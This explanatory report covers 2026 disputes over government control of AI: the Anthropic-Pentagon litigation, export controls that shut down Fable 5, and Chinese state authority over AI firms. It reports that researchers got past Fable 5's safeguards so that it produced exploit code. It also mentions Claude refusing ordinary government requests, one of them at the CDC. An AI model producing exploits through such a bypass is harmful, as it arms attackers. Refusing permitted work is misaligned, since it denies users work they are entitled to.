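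Lin held that section 3252 required more than distrust. She read the law as covering covert acts such as hacking, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. His letters to Congress did not discuss milder measures. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the regulations required it to come from the under secretary for intelligence. Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations beforehand, which violated its right to due process. The government admitted that no statute allowed the ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

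She also thought the government's conduct contradicted its stated fears. The government had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national defence just before calling it a threat, and in April it was discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model. The first contradiction is weaker than it looks, because a government may well depend on a supplier it distrusts. It is much harder to explain why Michael wanted to sign a contract with Anthropic two days after calling it an unacceptable threat.

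However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another AI supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The judges in Washington were more reluctant to intervene, and on 8 April they declined to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

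Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that at the hearing on 19 May the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main problem was trust and that Anthropic might set new red lines. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a department that distrusts a product can simply stop buying it. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao seemed to favour the government. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach".

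They divided the same way on 25 September. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which depends largely on the meaning of two verbs. Anthropic had argued that section 4713 requires bad intent, because Congress meant it to stop hostile states and other bad actors. The majority disagreed, taking "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", neither of which implies malice. On this reading the law is about "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief for Anthropic.

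The majority then had to find that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that the company could do so after installation, but the court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates. The court also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests. One refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

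The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. It found that any procedural shortfalls were harmless because hearing from Anthropic first "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision (the wording is from the company's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). That is a troubling reason for skipping a hearing, because it gives suppliers less protection the more determined an official is.

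In her dissent, Henderson applied the same rules of interpretation to the statute, considered its legislative history, and concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce contractual limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

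The wording partly supports each side. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" suggest that the whole list is about hostile acts, but a person could "extract data" with or without malice. Henderson's warning about the consequences is more persuasive. The majority's test seems to fit SpaceX better than Anthropic, since SpaceX can change its satellite service during a battle, while Anthropic cannot access a model it has already delivered. A definition that covers most suppliers of modern software lets the defence secretary choose which of them to exclude.

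### Why the courts disagreed, and what remains in force

The courts split partly because they applied different statutes. "An adversary" who may "subvert" a system is a narrower category than "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, so each court could be right about the statute it applied.

One court found unconstitutional retaliation and the other did not, though both were judging the same officials' conduct in the same week. The wording of the statutes can't explain that difference, which came mainly from how far each court trusted the government. The D.C. Circuit called for "more deference" on national security. Lin accepted that she owed deference too, but she thought the officials' own statements and emails had contradicted their stated reasons.

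In practice the government needed only one victory. The position in late November 2026 was as follows.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Designation under section 4713 | In force |
| Designation under section 3252 | Blocked by Lin |
| Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic | Blocked by Lin |
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Lin has barred the agencies that acted on it from enforcing it |

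Anthropic therefore cannot take on new defence contracts, and contractors may not use its models in their work for the Pentagon, as MeriTalk reported when the court first left the designation in place. Contractors can still use Claude in their other business, and civilian agencies can still buy it. Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to use Claude.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept if the ruling covers as many suppliers as Henderson fears. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the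 full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favored the executive, but three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The government had also appealed against Lin's temporary order of March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### A worked example: data that the government buys

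To understand the surveillance dispute, suppose a defence intelligence agency legally buys a year of location records for two million phones in the United States from a data broker. The records contain no names, but they show that each phone stays at one address overnight. To look for spies, an analyst asks an AI model to match the phones to property records and list everyone who visited any of a dozen foreign consulates, along with their employers and regular contacts. Nearly everyone on the list is an ordinary American who needed a visa.

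Anthropic's usage policy would forbid this as mass surveillance of Americans, even if the purchase was lawful. The policy has two weaknesses. Somebody must decide where "mass" surveillance begins, since tracing one suspect's phone clearly doesn't qualify but tracing five hundred might. Anthropic also would not know about the request, so the ban depends on the agency obeying it or on somebody leaking a breach, as happened with Microsoft and Unit 8200.

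An "all lawful purposes" clause would probably allow it. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain someone's location history from a phone company. But *Carpenter* did not concern purchases, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think it needed a warrant for data it buys. Other rules might restrict how the agency keeps or shares the list. The agency's own lawyers would be the first to decide whether the work was lawful, probably in secret.

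A statute could block the analysis at an earlier stage by banning the purchase of the data. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have barred police and intelligence agencies from buying such records from brokers instead of getting a court order. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. It would have applied to every agency, whichever AI model the analyst used. But a law about buying data does not necessarily cover the analysis of data the government already holds, where AI makes the most difference.

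| Rule | Is the list allowed? | Who decides first? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | No | The agency, then the supplier if it finds out | The supplier cannot see the use |
| "All lawful purposes" clause | Probably yes | The agency's lawyers | The law predates the technology |
| Statute on bought data | No, without a court order | A judge | It may not cover data already held |

This is why the clause was worth fighting over. The Pentagon could truthfully say that it wanted only lawful uses, but Anthropic could point out that those uses included something most people would call mass surveillance.

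### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. The extracts OpenAI published allow its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a term in early March that prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, including by using purchased personal data.

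In an internal memo of 27 February, later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". The criticism seems fair for the weapons term, which applies only where Pentagon policy already requires human control and would stop applying if the Pentagon dropped that requirement. It is less fair for the later term on bought data, which Amodei had not seen when he wrote the memo. On its face, that term would forbid the consulate list, so it restricts more than an "all lawful purposes" clause would. But the word "deliberately" gives the Pentagon some leeway, and OpenAI may find a breach as hard to detect as Anthropic would.

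If the Pentagon could accept such a limit from OpenAI, the content of Anthropic's surveillance limit was probably not the whole problem. The Pentagon may also have objected to how Anthropic presented it. OpenAI described its limits as restating or clarifying the law, while Anthropic described its limits as conditions set by the company. Amodei gave a political explanation, writing that the administration disliked Anthropic for supporting AI regulation and not supporting Trump. The public record fits either explanation, and both may be true.

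In May 2026 Google and other companies agreed to supply the Pentagon with models for classified networks. Hegseth's January memorandum required the clause in every AI contract, so the companies presumably accepted it in some form. Their agreements weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, because the Pentagon no longer relied on one company's model for classified work. The government still worked with Anthropic on Mythos, and in June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models.

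### Who should set the limits

Hegseth and Trump argue that elected leaders should decide how the military fights, and that a company which keeps a veto has taken a power nobody gave it. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, argues this more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that companies may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier becoming critical to the military's missions and then reserving control over lawful uses, because commanders can't plan around a tool that may come with new conditions.

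This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch, but it does not justify punishing Anthropic for refusing. An election gives a government authority over its own forces, but does not entitle it to every private product on whatever terms it likes. The democratic argument is also weaker for surveillance than for weapons. Voters can hold a government to account only if they can organise and criticise it without fear, and mass surveillance of citizens threatens their ability to do so.

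The case for letting Anthropic set limits is that it trained Claude and has studied how it fails, so it is well placed to judge whether the model can safely choose human targets. Manufacturers routinely state what their products can't safely do, and a buyer who ignores the warning takes the risk. Here, though, civilians and soldiers would bear much of the risk, so Anthropic has a moral reason to refuse this use as well as a commercial one.

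But someone can know that a model makes mistakes without knowing how many mistakes a war justifies. That depends on the alternatives, including the mistakes human soldiers make, and the Pentagon knows more about those alternatives. The physicists on the Scientific Panel conceded a similar point in 1945. Suppliers also can't be relied on to maintain limits on use. Google dropped its pledge on weapons after less than seven years, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. If the public relied on companies to prevent surveillance, its protection would depend on which company held the contract.

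Congress has the best claim to set lasting limits. It is elected, it can bind every agency and supplier at once, and a new contract can't undo a statute. Both sides' positions also depend on the laws Congress passes. The Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" standard is only as protective as the law, and Amodei complained that surveillance law had fallen behind.

Congress, however, has done little. The bill on bought data stalled in the Senate. A Senate bill would make large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report incidents, according to The Vanguard USA, but a reporting requirement would not forbid any use. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the department can rewrite it. Even a good statute would be hard to enforce on classified networks, where few people outside the executive branch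 can see what the models do.

Until Congress acts, it makes sense to let suppliers refuse some uses and let the Pentagon buy elsewhere. This protects the public only modestly, since another company will usually accept the work, but it brings the disagreement into the open, where legislators can see what the law currently permits. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes open disagreement less likely, because suppliers with doubts have a strong reason to stay quiet if insisting on a contract term can get an American company treated as a security risk.

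## US government control over the release of AI models in 2026

The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about how the government could use Claude. In June 2026 the government began deciding whether anyone else could use Anthropic's newest models, and its first order led the company to switch them off for all customers worldwide.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The Pegasus spyware gets into phones through such flaws, using code called an exploit. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners.

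Alex Stamos, a former Facebook chief security officer, thinks Mythos is probably the best model for finding such flaws and is especially good at writing working exploits. But he told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that it was not "the unbeatable cyber God" people made it out to be. He added that Anthropic was partly to blame for its later trouble because it had played up the model's abilities.

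A model like Mythos is hard to control because attackers and defenders ask it for the same thing. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang both want a list of the flaws in the hospital's software, and differ only in what they do with it. Anthropic therefore restricted who could use Mythos, although no American law required it to.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI models on 21 May, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. PBS reported that he told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead over China. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that must approve new medicines before companies can sell them.

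On 2 June he signed a version as Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave three officials 60 days to design a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold. The officials were the Treasury secretary, the defense secretary, acting through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary, acting through the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Under the order's wording, a model's skill at biology or chemistry does not count.

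The officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. If it will be, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help officials choose "trusted partners", who will use the model before the public does. Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as ending with public release. The order does not limit how long the public must then wait.

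The order binds federal agencies, not companies. It states that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance, so a developer could ignore the framework without breaking the law. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the framework voluntary in form but notes that the classified benchmarks and the review window were this administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

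### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a few partners to use in defensive work. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic trained it to refuse dangerous requests and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block any that look harmful. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the company had at first thought models of this class too dangerous for the public but was now confident in its new guardrails.

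Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export either model or to give any foreign national access to it, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

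Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it immediately needs a licence. The department does not have to consult the public before sending one. It has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the law website Just Security. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, later told Congress that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications, therefore had no formal say.

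Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening. It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a customer is, but not the customer's nationality, so blocking particular countries would have been much easier. By choosing nationality as the test, the department in effect shut the models down worldwide, whether or not it meant to.

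### When using a model counts as an export

If a company in Texas shows a controlled engine design to an Indian engineer who works there, American export law can treat this as an export to India, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this kind of export, called a deemed export, happens when someone in the United States releases controlled "technology" or source code to a foreign person.

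To apply that rule to Fable, the department had to take two new steps, treating the model as controlled technology and treating letting somebody use it as a release. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that make it up, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Giving them to a foreigner would resemble handing over the engine design. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers weights the best fit for export law. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights; they send a request to a server and get an answer back.

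Between 2009 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised in three opinions that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown. In January the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

One way the department could defend the letter is to argue that access to a model may leak technology a little at a time. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that giving a foreigner finished software is not a deemed export under export law, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

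Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that some of the answers are themselves controlled technology. Working code for breaking into a power station might count as information necessary for using a cyber weapon. That argument would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it hardly explains why a translator in Lisbon could not use Fable to check punctuation. To justify blocking both, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the two kinds of request.

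Lutnick also relied on a rule about the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, although he barred foreigners of every nationality. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on that argument.

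### The evidence about Fable 5

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

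Anthropic first replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the method as a narrow jailbreak, meaning a way past a model's safeguards that unlocks only a few behaviours, and argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. When Anthropic later tested this claim, eight other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, produced the same exploit demonstration as Fable. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's view of the risk in an open letter that Stamos organised.

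Amazon's finding deserves some weight, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and so had little reason to exaggerate. But Anthropic's test is good evidence that the report did not justify a shutdown, since foreigners could already get the same results from Kimi. The test can't show whether the same method would have uncovered harder flaws that only Fable could find, though Anthropic says the method exposed no such abilities.

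Kessler's testimony makes the decision harder to understand. He told Congress that it was based on a risk evaluation, not a phone call, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, was responsible for such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If both accounts are right, the department restricted a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly, though those experts may have tested the safeguards only after the letter.

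### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, and customers got Fable back on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

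According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved American organisations would get Mythos 5. Anthropic publicly promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with technical staff and computing power. Some of this continued existing work, but the government, which had begun by denying the models to foreigners, ended up with more access to them itself.

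OpenAI received a government request, not an order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concludes from the delay that the government was not singling out Anthropic.

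Anthropic got harsher treatment than OpenAI. If Sacks is right, this may be because Anthropic refused a request while OpenAI accepted one. Hostility to Anthropic may also have contributed, since Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

### How voluntary the framework is

In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. A framework is hardly voluntary if refusing to take part can lead to an export ban. *The Once And Future Fable #4*, by the blogger TheZvi, relays New York Times reporting that by late June Meta was the only holdout among the large developers and the administration was pressing it to submit its models for review.

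The White House announced that it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would use the framework. The text was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

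The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wants access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). This includes models that the order doesn't cover, although the agency would have to test some weaker models to know which are above its threshold.

At the end of September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check that the monitoring worked. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint the auditors and that the accord sets no common testing method. In December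 the companies agreed to have the internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the month and to hold the first board committee reviews by 31 January 2027, according to the Romanian agency Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*.

The accord leaves release decisions to the companies, so it does not replace the NSA's review. The table compares how the government influenced AI developers in 2026.

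| Instrument | Legally binding on the company? | What the government gets | Published criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | No | Early access to models and a say in who uses them first | None, as the threshold is classified |
| "Is informed" letter | Yes | A ban on foreign access without a licence | None for AI models |
| Request to delay, as with GPT-5.6 | No | A limited first release | None |
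| White House accord | No | Promises of internal checks and outside audits | General principles only |

### The task force and the models that officials rejected

In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

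The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. It will also recommend how to strengthen the government's response to AI incidents under existing authorities, according to the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, cited in *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar*. Clayton oversees the NSA, and intelligence agencies had been seeking a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

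Michael has since gone further than Kessler. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that he vowed in an interview to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. Lutnick's letter at least followed a claim that a particular model was dangerous, whereas Michael described using export controls to influence companies' behaviour, which is a poor use of a law meant to keep technology from adversaries.

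In December VandeHei, who also reported the request to pause cryptography research, wrote that the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally slowing their release. He added that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name the models, their developers or his sources for this claim, and no other outlet is known to have confirmed it. It is unclear what "rejected" means under a voluntary framework. Officials may have threatened an export order, or a developer may have accepted their advice.

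### The case for government control

The best argument for letting officials act without a new law is speed. A model can reach hundreds of millions of people within days, and withdrawing it does not undo attacks already carried out. Lutnick's letter took effect within hours, whereas an ordinary regulation takes months to write. Review before release is better, because testers can find a problem while only the developer has the model. Trusted partners then have time to repair their software before attackers can use the model to search it for flaws.

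Even some critics, such as De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, consider pre-release security review reasonable in principle, since governments have reviewed other dual-use technologies before release for decades.

VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for attacks. The think tank Third Way argues in *Check Before Launch* that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small to assess models reliably. Some of the NSA's knowledge has to stay secret, because publishing its tests in detail could show rivals which attacks it worries about.

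But the NSA's two jobs conflict here, as they did over encryption. Early access to a model that finds vulnerabilities helps the agency spy even if the public never gets the model, so the agency may be too slow to approve a release, or may want to keep some of the flaws it finds secret.

The fear of Chinese theft is a weak reason to delay releases, as it was for pausing cryptography research. Delay limits distillation, which requires access to the model, but it does not protect the weights. A ban on release also does not stop a company from developing and using stronger models internally, as TheZvi points out. If the main danger came from what a developer's own systems might do, restricting customer access would not address it.

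### Licensing without a statute

Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the arrangement the functional equivalent of a licensing regime. The executive branch decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, though Congress never voted to give the executive branch these powers. He warns that an administration operating under secret rules could treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. He presents this as a hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it happened.

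Companies also cannot tell in advance whether officials will object to a model. De Mooy contrasts this with the old encryption rules, under which officials published the key lengths that needed a licence but kept their assessment methods secret. She proposes a public threshold for AI, based on abilities or computing power, alongside the classified tests. Cyber ability is much harder to measure than key length, because it depends on the tools and instructions people give the model, so a public threshold would be rough. It would still help companies plan, and officials could reserve the classified tests for close cases.

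A company that disagrees with the NSA has no published way to appeal. It can sue over an export order, but it has little to challenge in court if the government only makes a request. The Atlantic Council article proposes requiring officials to make a written finding of broad and continuing harm before suspending a widely used model. They would send the finding to Congress within 48 hours, and the suspension would end after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. CAISI would do the safety reviews, and the export control bureau could act only on CAISI's findings.

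These rules would still have allowed emergency action in June, but they would have forced officials to explain the harm Fable was causing, which they still have not done publicly.

The shutdown angered Europeans and took a useful tool away from people who defend computer networks, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations. The ban on foreign staff could have prevented some of the people best able to repair the safeguards from doing so. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) blames the lack of a standard evaluation process and of proportionate remedies. For example, officials could have given Anthropic a few days to block Amazon's method while limiting Fable's answers about cybersecurity.

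The government can defend keeping the tests secret, but secrecy is much harder to justify for the rules, because a foreign spy gains little from learning how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can appeal.

### What the companies have asked for

The AI companies have themselves asked for some regulation. Days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers.

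Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first measure because other models could do the same things. A scale written by the companies would favour their own judgement of what is serious, but it would give officials and developers specific criteria to debate before a shutdown.

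OpenAI has asked for less. According to Mayer Brown, it accepted the limited release of GPT-5.6 as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". In the September accord, all six companies agreed only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

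Anthropic has an interest in equal rules, since its competitors kept selling their models while Fable was off. Large developers can also afford testing and legal advice that small rivals cannot. But a statute could also limit Anthropic's control over its own releases. Its promises to give officials early access are voluntary, while a law with the blocking power Amodei described would let the government stop a release even when the company was sure the model was safe.

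## China: state authority over AI firms

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, sued twice and won once. A Chinese AI firm would find it much harder to refuse the state or beat it in court, because Chinese law obliges firms to help the intelligence services, and the courts work under the Communist Party's leadership. But the state has used its powers over AI firms unevenly, and the evidence for some of the strictest measures comes only from unnamed sources.

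### The National Intelligence Law and military-civil fusion

Under Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law* (2017), every organisation and citizen must support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and keep its secrets. Intelligence agencies may also require "necessary support" from a particular organisation or person, according to a summary by the legal website China Justice Observer. For example, an agency could ask an AI company for a customer's conversations and expect it to keep the request secret. WITA's *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law* contrasts the law with China's Counterespionage Law, which is mainly defensive and requires people to help stop foreign spies.

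Chinese officials have told foreign critics to read Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law together with Article 8, which requires intelligence work to be lawful and to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. But no independent body can check whether the intelligence agencies comply. The law allows the state to demand help, but its text doesn't show how often the state does so.

The law concerns intelligence, so it does not require companies to build targeting software for the army. The government relies on military-civil fusion for that, a strategy that President Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping made central to defence policy. It aims to move civilian technology into the armed forces and to let civilian firms compete with the state-owned companies that have long dominated defence contracts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick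 and Chou, 2025) finds that the strategy works mostly through encouragement and changes to purchasing rules, and describes no requirement for private firms to bid.

### Which firms sell AI to the armed forces

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 contract winners and studied the 338 that had won at least two.

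| Type of supplier | Number of suppliers | Total value of contracts with a stated price | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Companies reporting no state ownership made up nearly three-quarters of these suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but received only about a quarter of the money. Eleven of the fifteen most frequent winners were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector. The state electronics group CETC won the most contracts, with 90. Among companies reporting no state ownership, iFlytek Digital won the most, with 20, including one for a speech translation system.

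These figures leave out classified purchases, and the notices that gave a price total $535.5 million over two years, compared with an annual military budget of several hundred billion dollars. The ownership categories are also imprecise because they rely on companies' own reports. Sichuan Tengden sold the PLA a combat drone that has flown missions around Japan and Taiwan. It is counted as having no state ownership, even though a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it and two regional governments invested heavily in it.

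Still, the records look more like a market than conscription. At least 3,789 organisations bid for the contracts, and a successful bidder could hope for subsidies and more profitable secret work later. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* finds that the PLA publishes explicit requests for sensitive technology, such as tools for making deepfakes, probably to reach commercial suppliers. An army that could requisition what it wanted would have less reason to advertise. But a list of bidders doesn't show which firms bid reluctantly. No Chinese AI firm has publicly left a military project after a staff protest, as Google did with Project Maven, and outsiders can't tell whether employees had no objections or were afraid to raise them.

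The PLA can also use models without any supplier's consent. In November 2024, reports emerged that it had adapted Meta's Llama model, which anyone can download, for military purposes. Meta's terms forbade this, but the company could not enforce them, according to The Diplomat's *Is China Waking up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024).

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of companies that it considers supporters of the Chinese military, according to the Japanese trade-control organisation CISTEC. Alibaba sued the Pentagon the same month, according to a bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre. Neither the listing nor the lawsuit is enough to show whether Alibaba supplies the Chinese military. The listing is a rival government's accusation, and Alibaba has commercial reasons to fight it whether or not it is true.

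### Clearance for public AI services

A company needs official clearance to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. The company tests its own model and submits the results, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can also test the model.

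The assessment mostly covers what the model writes. The Diplomat quotes requirements that models "[a]dhere to socialist values" and produce nothing that "divides the nation". Under a 2024 technical standard, human reviewers had to find at least 90 percent of sampled answers acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it was supposed to refuse, but no more than 5 percent of the harmless ones.

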